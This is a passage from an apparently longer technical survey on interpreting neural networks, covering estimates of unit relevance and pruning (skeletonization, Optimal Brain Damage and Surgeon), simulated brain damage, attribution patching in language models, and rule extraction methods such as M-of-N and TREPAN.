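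Many developmental psychologists instead held that children's concepts depend on informal theories about causes, such as what makes living things grow, and some thought that infants are born with a basic grasp of physics. Rogers and McClelland objected that nobody had described how such a theory is stored in memory or how it guides learning. They also noted that the network learns properties common to all items very quickly, so infants could acquire early knowledge, such as that unsupported objects fall, without being born with it. This shows only that fast learning is possible, and they acknowledged that their account could not rule out the other factors psychologists had proposed.

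Rumelhart's network and almost every useful network since have nonlinear units, so results about deep linear networks may not apply to them. Saxe and colleagues plotted the paths of hidden vectors in their linear theory beside those from Rogers and McClelland's simulation, and the two diagrams look alike, with the same successive splits. They call the linear network a model of how nonlinear networks learn, not of what they can compute. However, the resemblance is qualitative, and the data suit the theory well. Each item has its own input unit, so the inputs are unrelated, as the equations require, and a linear network can represent the whole table. A linear network cannot learn exclusive-or.

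### Unequal frequencies and language models

In the four-item example, every item appears equally often. In ordinary text, some words are thousands of times as common as others, and the theory suggests that this can change the order of learning. While the weights are still tiny, the corrections to them depend almost entirely on how often each input occurs with each output. Suppose the canary appears five times as often as each of the other three items. The strongest mode, with a singular value of 8.8, then consists almost entirely of the canary's properties, and "can fly" is nearly as strong in it as "can move". The network would begin by treating every item as a canary, and would learn that the canary can fly before it learned to separate animals from plants.

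Learning broad categories before narrow ones is therefore not a universal rule. In a language model, the order should depend on which words are common and which occur in similar contexts, and grammatical regularities may well be stronger than the division between plants and animals. Some developers save copies of a language model throughout training, so researchers can sample its activation vectors over time, as Rogers and McClelland did. They would also need to check word frequency, because a category of common words may separate early even if those words occur in dissimilar contexts.

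A transformer also departs from the theory's assumptions because its input vectors change during training and its output depends on many earlier words instead of a single item. A sudden improvement during training might come from a mode with an S-shaped curve, or from several parts of the network beginning to work together. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from the loss curve alone, so they would have to track the relevant directions and weights through the transition.

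## Estimating what a unit or weight contributes by removing it

When Rogers and McClelland added noise to Rumelhart's network, they disturbed a whole set of weights at once, so they could not tell how much any one weight mattered. A more direct test is to remove a single unit or weight and measure how much worse the network performs. Testing every part this way was slow on the computers of the late 1980s, so researchers found ways to estimate the effect of a removal without carrying it out.

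### Relevance

Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, define the relevance of unit i as the error without the unit minus the error with it:

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

They give several reasons why a unit's outgoing weights are a poor guide to its importance. Its effects on the next layer may cancel out. The units it feeds may already be so strongly on or off that more input makes no difference, or they may have little influence themselves. And if the unit's activity hardly changes from one input to another, a bias could replace it.

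Measuring relevance directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. To avoid this, Mozer and Smolensky attach an imaginary gate αᵢ to each unit, which multiplies the activity it sends on:

oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ)

With αᵢ = 1 the unit works normally, and with αᵢ = 0 it has no influence. Relevance is therefore the error at 0 minus the error at 1. If the error changed along a straight line between these two points, its slope at 1 would be enough to calculate the difference:

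ρ̂ᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ, at αᵢ = 1

One backward pass gives this derivative for every unit. The gates stay at 1, so they are needed only in the derivation. Because the derivative fluctuated during training, Mozer and Smolensky used a running average, computed as 0.8 times the previous average plus 0.2 times the new derivative.

They trained their networks on the usual squared error but calculated relevance from the sum of the absolute differences, Σ|t − o|, between the targets t and the outputs o. The squared error gives poor estimates once the outputs are close to their targets. Turning a gate down has the same effect as shrinking all of the unit's outgoing weights in proportion, so

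∂E/∂αᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ

Training pushes every derivative on the right towards zero, so in a perfectly trained network the estimate based on the squared error would be zero for every unit, however important.

A network with four on-off inputs, A to D, shows how much the choice of error measure matters. Its output should be on if A and B are both on, or if all four inputs are off. Backpropagation finds a solution in which one hidden unit handles the rule and another the exception. Without the exception unit, the network would still be right for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. Over 100 runs, the average estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, wrongly ranking the exception unit higher. The network learns the exception last, so the larger error that remains on that one input dominates the calculation.

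### Trimming a network down to a rule

Skeletonization trains a network, removes the unit with the lowest estimated relevance, retrains, and repeats this a preset number of times. Mozer and Smolensky hoped to end with a network simple enough to describe as a rule, even if it made a few mistakes.

In one task, input A determined the answer by itself, while B and C were only partly correlated with it and D not at all. The weights from A, B, C and D were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, so someone reading a Hinton diagram would have thought that B and C mattered. The estimated relevance was 0.46 for A and within 0.03 of zero for the others.

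In another task, the network had to separate eastbound from westbound trains described by seven features. Two features are enough, either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. The trained network used nearly all seven, because six were partly correlated with the answer. When Mozer and Smolensky trimmed the inputs to two, they got one of the working pairs in all 100 runs. Choosing two inputs at random would succeed 9.5% of the time.

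However, the rule describes the trimmed network, not the one Mozer and Smolensky started with, which also used other features. Retraining after each removal can also change what the remaining units compute. The method therefore finds a small set of inputs sufficient to solve the problem, which is more informative about the problem than about the original network.

Trimming also helped networks learn. On a task where two control inputs select which of four data inputs to copy to the output, networks with four hidden units failed in 17% of runs, while those that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed. Mozer and Smolensky were somewhat surprised that removing a hidden unit often left performance above the training criterion even before retraining, because they had expected a network with spare units to spread its solution across all of them.

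### Optimal Brain Damage

Yann LeCun had independently developed a similar procedure for single connections. With John Denker and Sara Solla at AT&T Bell Laboratories, he then replaced the first derivative with the second. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, start from the general formula for how the error changes when every weight uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ:

δE = Σᵢ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + higher-order terms

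Here gᵢ is the first derivative of the error with respect to a weight, and hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to two weights. The table of all the hᵢⱼ is called the Hessian. For their network of about 2,600 adjustable weights, it has 6.5 million entries. They simplify the formula with three approximations:

- The extremal approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, so every gᵢ is zero and the first sum disappears.
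- The diagonal approximation assumes that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the costs of deleting each one, so the terms that combine two different weights disappear.
- The quadratic approximation ignores the higher-order terms.

Deleting weight k changes it by −uₖ, so what remains is its saliency:

sₖ = ½ hₖₖuₖ²

A small weight can have a high saliency. If a weight of 0.5 has a second derivative of 8, deleting it raises the estimated error by 1. Deleting a weight of 2 with a second derivative of 0.1 raises it by only 0.2. A method that deletes the smallest weights first would choose the wrong one. Computing the diagonal second derivatives takes about as much work as ordinary backpropagation.

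Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies predicted the error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. Beyond that, the actual error rose faster than predicted because the terms that the approximations ignore became important. With retraining, the network lost 60% of its weights with almost no change in performance.

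They also used saliency to study a larger version of the network with 10,000 weights, and were surprised to find that they could remove the entire second-to-last layer. Removing it increased the squared error tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits. Whether the layer was dispensable therefore depends on how performance is measured.

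### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found that the diagonal approximation was wrong for every problem they had studied. The terms it drops were often as large as the ones it keeps. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian H, and when it deletes a weight it also adjusts all the others to keep the error as low as possible. The saliency of weight q is

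L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. If the Hessian is diagonal, this is the same as the formula in Optimal Brain Damage.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, the error's second derivative with respect to each is 1, and their mixed second derivative is 0.9, which means that they do nearly the same job. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a saliency of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one and raises the other from 1 to 1.9, and the error grows by only 0.095. The diagonal approximation underestimates the increase in error from deleting both, predicting 1.0 when the full formula gives 1.9.

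Hassibi and Stork tried the methods on an exclusive-or network with nine weights, one of them unnecessary. In the example they describe, Optimal Brain Damage and deletion by size each removed a necessary weight, and retraining could not repair the network. When they trained the network from different starting weights, only Optimal Brain Surgeon removed the unnecessary weight every time.

They also trained a smaller version of NETtalk with 5,546 weights. Pruning reduced it to 2,438 weights, and a second round of training and pruning left 1,560. The test error fell about 11%, from 5,259 to 4,701. This suggests that most of the original weights did nothing useful on new words. It does not show what the remaining weights represented, and 1,560 are still too many to read one at a time. The method was more helpful for interpretation on the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks with simple logical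 rules. On one of them, it cut the network from 39 weights to 4 without loss of accuracy.

### Saturation and redundancy

Estimates from derivatives can be badly wrong even in a network with one hidden unit. Suppose the unit has activity 1 and feeds a logistic output unit with a weight of 10, and the output's bias is −5. The output's total is 5, so its activity is 0.993. Without the hidden unit the total is −5 and the activity 0.007, so removing the unit lowers the output by 0.987. The first-order estimate multiplies the weight by the slope of the logistic function at 5:

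10 × 0.993 × (1 − 0.993) ≈ 0.066

This estimate is about fifteen times too small because the output is saturated. It lies on the flat part of the S-shaped curve, where the slope doesn't reflect the steep drop further down. If the target is 1 and the error is the absolute difference, the true change in output is exactly the unit's relevance, and the estimated change is exactly the estimate used in skeletonization. With half the squared error, the true relevance is 0.493 and the estimate is 0.0004, so using the absolute error avoids most of the problem but not all of it.

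The mistake can also change how units rank in importance. Suppose another hidden unit with activity 1 feeds a different output, which has no bias, through a weight of 0.4. Removing this unit lowers that output from 0.599 to 0.5, a change of 0.099, and the estimate is 0.096. Skeletonization would therefore remove the first hidden unit, even though it matters ten times as much.

Exact measurement has a different weakness, which is that it can make each of two redundant units look dispensable even though the network needs at least one of them. Suppose two hidden units both have activity 1 and a weight of 10 to the same output, which has a bias of −5. The output's total is 15 and its activity is almost exactly 1. Removing either unit lowers the total to 5 and the activity to 0.993, a drop of only 0.007. Removing both lowers the activity to 0.007. A more accurate estimate of single removals would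 not help, because their effects are in fact small. Skeletonization partly copes with this problem by recalculating relevance after every removal.

Neurologists have long known of a similar pattern in brains. Damage to one hemisphere often has little effect, while damage to the same area in both can be catastrophic, even when the same total amount of tissue is damaged. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues found the same difference in a recurrent network and in a simple feedforward one.

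### Damage as an explanation

Psychologists instead removed units to find out whether a damaged network makes the same mistakes as a patient with brain damage. The most influential example concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain injury. Patients make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean", but almost all also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Theories that divided reading into separate processing stages had to assume that these patients had injuries to several stages.

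Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice published a network in 1991 that offered a simpler explanation. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes it in detail. The network learned to turn the spelling of 40 short words into their meanings. Its 28 letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 units for features of meaning, such as "brown" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units received activity from the meaning units and sent activity back. Over several steps, this loop pulled an approximate meaning towards the exact meaning of the nearest known word. Each known meaning was an attractor, like the fixed points in the networks that learned grammars.

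Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, at different places in the network. They counted a response only if the resulting pattern was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to that meaning than to any other. Errors could be visual (reading "cat" as "cot"), semantic (reading "cat" as "dog"), or a mixture of both (reading "cat" as "rat"). With one exception, every type of damage produced all three kinds of error more often than random responses would. Damage near the letter units led to relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meaning units led to relatively more semantic ones.

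"Cat" and "cot" look alike but have very different meanings, and it is hard for a network to produce very different outputs from similar inputs. The clean-up loop makes this easier because the two words can start from similar patterns of meaning, as long as each lies within the region from which the loop pulls it to the attractor for the right word. Damage shifts the boundaries of these regions, so "cat" may end up at the meaning of "cot". Visual errors can therefore arise even when the damage is confined to the part of the network that handles meaning.

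This result shows that a single injury could cause both kinds of error, which earlier theories had not explained, though patients' brains may work differently. Plaut and Shallice tried several other architectures and a different learning procedure to test how much the result depended on the design. The pattern of errors remained as long as attractors operated somewhere after the damaged part.

Hinton and Shallice also found that after they cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of the food words correctly but at most 34% of the words in any other category. The effect disappeared in a second copy of the network that started from different random weights. A neurologist who saw this pattern in a patient might have concluded that the brain stores knowledge of food separately.

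Double dissociations, in which one injury impairs task X but not task Y and another does the reverse, call for similar caution. Neuropsychologists often took them as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each task. In one of Plaut and Shallice's networks, damage to the direct path from letters to meanings harmed abstract words more, and severe damage to the clean-up path harmed concrete words more. Yet the network had no module for either kind of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up path and depended less on the direct one. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) developed this case into a general objection to inferring modules from double dissociations. Chater agrees that double dissociations cannot reveal modules, but argues that lesion data can still rule out theories, because a pattern of damage that a whole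 class of models cannot reproduce counts against all of them.

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, compared the effects of removing hidden units with a separate analysis of what each unit responded to. On one task, the two methods mostly agreed. Removing units that encoded single input bits impaired performance on the patterns that followed the general rule, and removing units that detected exceptions impaired performance on the exceptions. In a network that classified logical arguments, however, removing one unit caused errors only on "if … then" problems, although the unit also responded to "not both … and" problems. The remaining units could evidently handle those without it, so removing the unit showed which problems the network needed it for but did not reveal everything it did.

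How the researcher damages the network may matter too. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, examined a claim that cutting connections and adding noise to weights imitate two different brain diseases. In the original model of knowledge about objects, noise affected animal names more than artefact names, while cutting connections affected both. Only one of their two replications gave the same result. They traced the difference to statistical properties of the training data. With an earlier set of training data for the same model, cutting connections harmed artefact names more. In a second model, a simple recurrent network that imitated routine actions, four of the five kinds of damage they tried had equivalent effects.

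### From removal to patching

Activation patching in language models replaces a component's activity with its value on another input, whereas a lesion usually sets it to zero, so the two methods can give very different results. If a unit has activity 1 on every input, removing it may change the output a great deal, but patching in its activity from another input changes nothing. Zero may also be a value the unit never takes in normal use. A patch uses a value that does occur, but its result applies only to the difference between the two chosen inputs.

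Language models have so many components that testing all of them by patching is expensive. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates the effects from derivatives. If a is a component's activity, δ is the change that the patch would make, and M is a measure of the output, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ · ∂M/∂a

A patch that sets the activity to zero has δ = −a. If M is the error, the estimate is −a · ∂E/∂a, which is Mozer and Smolensky's formula, because their gate multiplies a. Researchers usually choose M to be the difference between the model's scores for two answers, taken before the model converts scores to probabilities. Like the absolute error in skeletonization, this choice avoids one place where the slope could vanish, but saturation can still occur inside the model.

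Aaquib Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). The match was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the real effects. Overestimates occur when the starting point is on a steep part of a curve that soon flattens. In the logistic example, changing the output's bias to −10 makes its total input 0. The estimate is then 2.5, but removing the unit lowers the output by only 0.5.

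The opposite mistake is common in attention, which determines how much each position in a transformer's text takes from earlier ones. Attention weights depend on how well a "query" at one position matches a "key" at another. If only one key changes, the weight follows a logistic curve, so a saturated weight gives a misleadingly small derivative. Kramár and colleagues, in *AtP* (2024), compute the change in the attention weights exactly and use derivatives only for the rest of the model. In the logistic example, this would give the correct 0.987 for the first step. With this correction, the estimates missed far fewer important components.

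Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to the activations. This term has the same form as the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage, but they keep the first-order term because training does not bring the derivatives with respect to activations to zero on a particular input.

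For the saturated unit above, the second-order estimate is 0.39, which is better than 0.066 but less than half the true value of 0.987. Zhang and Wang also split the change into several steps and recompute the derivatives at each one. With five steps, the estimate for the same unit is 0.994. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, their five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

Exact measurements can also correct the estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a few components account for most of the error, and that estimates for the same components tend to be wrong on different prompts. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Corrections learned from a small number of exact patches cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a task of completing factual statements. According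 to a survey cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), it is still an open problem whether first-order estimates are accurate enough in general.

Among the pruning papers, Le Cun and colleagues cite Mozer and Smolensky, and Hassibi and Stork cite Le Cun and colleagues. The related-work reviews by Zhang and Wang and by Zhang and colleagues cover patching, integrated gradients and other uses of second derivatives, but mention none of these three papers.

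The refinements still estimate the effect of changing one component at a time, so two redundant components can both receive low scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate individual effects do not guarantee an accurate account of a circuit when all its parts change together. In Zhang and Wang's formula, interactions appear as second-order terms for pairs of components, like the cross terms that Optimal Brain Damage ignores. Optimal Brain Surgeon could include these terms for a few thousand weights, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components, and ten thousand components have about 50 million pairs. Even the full set of pairwise terms would not show redundancy among three or more components.

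## Extracting rules from trained networks

Mozer and Smolensky trimmed networks, hoping that what remained could be described as a rule. Other researchers tried to extract rules directly, as if-then statements that a doctor or an engineer could check. They took as their example the expert system, a program that stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules and could explain a conclusion by listing the rules that led to it. Baron observes in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that the early studies of hidden layers were specific to particular domains, so researchers turned to more general forms of knowledge, such as an expert system's rules.

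In 1988 Stephen Gallant described "connectionist expert systems", which stored their knowledge in a network. To explain their conclusions, he wrote a routine that extracted rules from a simple network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, suggests that this was the origin of the field. Also in 1988, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano extracted rules from a network for medical diagnosis.

### Searching for sufficient conditions

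Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates the task with a single output unit that comes on when its total input is above 0. It has five on-off inputs with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. If the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because the third and fourth inputs cannot lower it. This gives a valid rule:

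if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then y

Without the condition on x₅, the total could fall to −3, so the rule would sometimes be wrong. Two more rules, "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" and "x₁ and x₃ and not x₅", complete the description of the unit.

To find rules for when a unit turns on, a subset method tests each input condition alone, then every pair, every triple and so on. It keeps the combinations that turn the unit on regardless of the other inputs, and deletes any rule that is a special case of a shorter one.

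A rule can require an input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations. Ten inputs allow 59,049, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. For a single unit, the signs of the weights reduce this to 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten inputs, because a rule never needs to require that an input with a positive weight is off. This reduction does not work for a whole network with hidden units, where the same input may raise the output in one context and lower it in another.

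Saito and Nakano looked for rules that relate a network's inputs directly to its outputs. They limited the number of conditions in a rule and considered only combinations that occurred in the training examples. With ten inputs, a limit of four conditions reduces the possible combinations from 59,049 to 4,521, but with a hundred inputs about 64 million would remain. The method also produced many rules, with more than 400 for just one of the network's 23 outputs, according to *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993).

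Their check could also accept a wrong rule. They turned on the inputs that the rule required and left the rest off, then also turned on the inputs that the rule excluded. If the network's answer changed from yes to no, they accepted the rule. Suppose the network answers yes only when x₁ is on and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all off. If a rule can have at most two negative conditions, the check could accept "x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃" because it never turns on x₄, even though the network answers no when x₁ and x₄ are both on.

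Other researchers, including LiMin Fu in 1991, searched one unit at a time. They wrote rules for each hidden unit in terms of the inputs and for each output in terms of the hidden units, then combined them. This method can use the signs of the weights to shorten the search, but it treats every hidden unit as either fully on or fully off. The rules are also readable only if individual hidden units mean something, and connectionists expected most useful hidden layers to use distributed representations.

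### The M-of-N method

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik noticed that subset searches often produced many rules that were variations on one idea. Instead of listing every combination, they looked for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". Their method takes six steps. Consider a unit with a threshold of 7 and four on-off inputs, with weights of 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 0.2:

1. **Cluster the weights.** The method keeps merging the closest groups of weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. The first three weights form one group, and 0.2 remains by itself.
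2. **Average each group.** The first three weights all become 4.0.
3. **Eliminate groups that make no difference.** The large weights can add up to 0, 4, 8 or 12. Adding 0.2 to any of these never carries the total across 7, so the fourth input goes.
4. **Adjust the thresholds.** The first three steps can change when units come on, so the method freezes the weights and retrains only the biases. It also makes the logistic function steeper, so that units behave more like switches. Here no adjustment is necessary, since any threshold between 4 and 8 gives the same answers.
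5. **Write the unit as a rule.** The unit comes on if 4.0 times the number of active inputs among the first three is greater than 7.
6. **Simplify.** One active input gives 4 and two give 8, so the rule becomes "at least 2 of the first 3".

A subset search would have given three rules for the same unit, one for each pair of inputs. The saving grows with the number of inputs, and a single rule requiring "at least 5 of 10" inputs replaces 252 separate rules.

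The third step can introduce errors. If the unit had sixteen weak inputs instead of one, each with a weight of 0.2, they could add up to 3.2. Together with one strong input, they would give 7.2, just above the threshold, so the group can change the unit's response. But the method also removes a group if switching it off doesn't change the unit's response to any training example. The resulting rule could be wrong for a new example that turns on many of the weak inputs at once.

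Towell and Shavlik's program, KBANN, converts an approximate set of rules from textbooks or experts into a network. Most conclusions get their own unit, with large weights on the connections from their conditions. KBANN also adds weak connections to the other inputs so that backpropagation can correct the rules, and the M-of-N method then converts the trained network back into rules. The original rules supply names for the hidden units, provided training does not greatly change what the units do.

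### Promoters and splice junctions

They tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. In the first, the network received 57 consecutive DNA letters and had to determine whether they contained a promoter, a short stretch of DNA where the protein that starts the copying of a gene attaches. In the second, it received 60 letters and had to recognise splice junctions, the borders between DNA that a cell uses to make a protein and DNA that it cuts out, and to do so for both kinds of border.

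| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used | 106 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy of the original rules | 50% | 61% |
| Rules from subset search | 322 | 364 |
| Fidelity of subset rules | 87% | 86% |
| Fidelity of M-of-N rules | 99% | 93% |

Fidelity is the percentage of examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer, measured here on the training examples. The original promoter rules rejected every sequence, so they were right only on the half that contained no promoter.

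The M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks on promoter sequences held back from training. They were significantly more accurate than the subset rules and the rules from three methods that did not use a neural network, including C4.5, a widely used program that learns decision trees. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were slightly better than the networks, but neither that difference nor the difference from C4.5 was statistically significant. The subset rules were much worse.

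The M-of-N method extracted nine rules from the promoter network, which had about 3,000 connections. One rule requires at least three matches with a short pattern of letters. Most of the others are harder to read. In one, each match with a five-letter pattern adds 4 points, each match with a second pattern adds 1.5, each match with a third subtracts 1.5, and the rule applies if the total is above 10. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than the network. Biologists already used similar scoring tables for DNA.

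The original rules included conditions on the twist of the DNA molecule, which involved nucleotides outside the two places where the protein attaches. The extracted rules showed that the trained network did not use them, so Towell and Shavlik concluded that these nucleotides matter less than biologists had proposed.

The M-of-N rules matched the network's correct answers far more often than its mistakes, a difference the overall fidelity figures don't show. On promoters, the rules agreed with 98% of the network's correct answers but only 10% of its mistakes. On splice junctions, they agreed with 95% of correct answers and 31% of mistakes. This would suit a biologist who wants to find promoters, but the rules would be of little help to someone who wants to know why the network makes mistakes.

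Towell and Shavlik thought that averaging and eliminating weights removed details that the network had learned from chance features of its training examples. In tests on the MONK's problems, whose correct rules are known, the M-of-N method usually recovered the whole concept from fewer examples than the network needed to classify every case correctly. The extracted rules outperformed the network partly because they did not copy it exactly, as was also true of the state machines that Omlin and Giles extracted from recurrent networks.

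### TREPAN

The M-of-N method works only if a network's weights fall into groups, its units behave like switches, and its hidden units have recognisable meanings. TREPAN, the algorithm in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, has none of these requirements and never uses the weights. It treats the network as an oracle that gives an output for any input, and builds a decision tree from those outputs. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a class.

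TREPAN first replaces the label of every training example with the network's answer, so the tree learns to imitate the network, including its mistakes. It then chooses the question that best separates the classes and tries to extend it into an M-of-N question, such as "are at least 2 of these 3 conditions true?". It divides the examples among the branches and repeats the process on each one.

An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of examples as the tree grows. The heart-disease data contain 303 patients, and after four questions that each divide the patients in half, a branch contains only about 19. TREPAN creates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a branch and has the network classify them. It draws the value of each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data. In the main experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each question.

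It also extends the tree where doing so is likely to improve fidelity most. For each branch n, it calculates

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the fraction of inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network there. A branch that receives 40% of inputs with a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. One that receives only 10% with a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends that one first. It stops extending a branch when nearly all the inputs there belong to one class, and the whole tree has a maximum size, which was 15 questions in these experiments.

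Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on examples that they had not used for training. The last column gives the agreement one would expect between two classifiers with these accuracies if their mistakes were unrelated:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.9% |
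| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
| Voting records | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84.4% |

On heart disease and voting records, the trees clearly reproduced the networks' behavior. On promoters, fidelity was only about five percentage points above the level expected by chance, so the tree was a decent classifier but a poor description of the network. The trees averaged 9 to 12 questions, while C4.5's tree for protein-coding DNA had 155.

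One of the harder cases in Craven's thesis was a version of NETtalk that learned only which syllables to stress. TREPAN's trees for this network had 26 questions on average and a fidelity of 91.0%. Fidelity kept rising as the trees grew, so a reader would have had to choose between a closer description and a shorter one.

Robert Crites and Andrew Barto trained a network for 60,000 simulated hours to control four elevators in a ten-storey building, and it beat the best existing control methods. For each situation, the network estimated the value of stopping and of continuing. Craven extracted a decision tree from the network that had only four questions but agreed with it in about 90% of cases. When they disagreed, the network's two estimates were usually almost equal, so the tree matched the network on most of the choices that mattered most according to its estimates. Craven did not test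 how well the tree would control the elevators by itself.

Because TREPAN ignores the weights, it could also be used with other kinds of opaque classifier, and Craven applied it to groups of twenty networks that diagnosed telephone faults together. But its trees describe only the relation between inputs and answers, so two networks with different hidden layers but the same answers would give the same tree. TREPAN's sampling also assumes that new inputs resemble the training data, so a tree with high fidelity on the test set may still disagree with the network on unusual inputs.

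### Rules with a guarantee

Sebastian Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents a method that can prove a rule correct for every input it covers. The method gives each unit a range of possible activations and tightens these ranges until they settle or contradict one another.

The exclusive-or network with hand-picked weights from the beginning of this report shows how the method works. Suppose the proposed rule is that the output is above 0.5 if the first input is at least 0.6 and the second is at most 0.4. The sum of the inputs then lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the first hidden unit's activity is between 0.731 and 1, and the second's is between 0 and 0.269. If the first unit were at its lowest while the second was at its highest, the output unit's total input would be 7.31 − 2.69 − 5 = −0.38, and the output would be below 0.5. Gallant's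 earlier method only passes ranges forward like this, so it would fail to confirm the rule.

Thrun's method assumes that the rule is false and works backwards as well. If the output is 0.5 or less, its total is at most 0, so

10h₁ − 10h₂ − 5 ≤ 0, which means h₁ ≤ h₂ + 0.5

Since h₂ is at most 0.269, h₁ is at most 0.769, and since h₁ is at least 0.731, h₂ is at least 0.231. For h₁ to be between 0.731 and 0.769, the inputs must add up to between 0.60 and 0.62. For h₂ to be between 0.231 and 0.269, they must add up to between 1.38 and 1.40. The sum cannot be in both ranges, so the rule holds for every pair of inputs in the region. For larger networks, linear programming does these calculations. The method never accepts a false rule, but it can fail to confirm a true one because it treats each layer of weights separately.

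Thrun tested rule extraction on a network that had learned how a robot arm's joint angles determine the position of the arm's tip. He wanted rules for telling safe positions from those where the arm would hit the table. Some rules were simple and broad. Under one, the arm was safe whenever the second joint was at 90.5 degrees or less and the third at 27.3 degrees or less, which covered 17.1% of all positions. But the first 100 rules covered only 47.8% of the positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. The border between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and each rule describes a rectangular block, so covering the positions near the border takes ever smaller blocks.

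### Two purposes and four criteria

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, organised this work into a classification that later researchers adopted. As Zhou describes it, decompositional methods, such as subset search, derive rules for each unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, treat the network as opaque and relate its inputs directly to its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. Thrun's method uses every weight but counts as pedagogical because its rules do not mention hidden units. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues continued the survey in *Truth will come to light* (1998) and added a fourth category, compositional, mainly for methods that extract state machines from recurrent networks.

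The 1995 survey also proposed four criteria for judging a set of rules:

- **Fidelity** is how often the rules give the same answer as the network.
- **Accuracy** is how often they give the right answer on new examples.
- **Consistency** means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify new examples in the same way.
- **Comprehensibility** depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

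Zhou pointed out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network misclassifies an example, a rule can match either the network's output or the correct label, but not both. Rules can therefore be more accurate than the network only by disagreeing with it. He traced the conflict to two different purposes. People who extract rules *using* a network want a readable and accurate classifier and have no reason to care about fidelity, while those who extract rules *for* a network want to understand it and should not care about accuracy.

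The M-of-N rules classified promoters well, partly because they did not reproduce the network's errors. They therefore explained the network least well where it made errors, which are the cases an engineer would want explained.

Counting rules and conditions is a crude measure of comprehensibility because it does not test whether anyone understands them. By this measure, a rule that adds up weighted scores for three patterns is about as comprehensible as one that requires all three, though most readers would find the scores harder to follow. Consistency is also limited as a measure, because two sets of rules can classify every example identically for completely different reasons. High consistency therefore does not mean that different networks solved the problem in the same way.

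### How long a faithful description has to be

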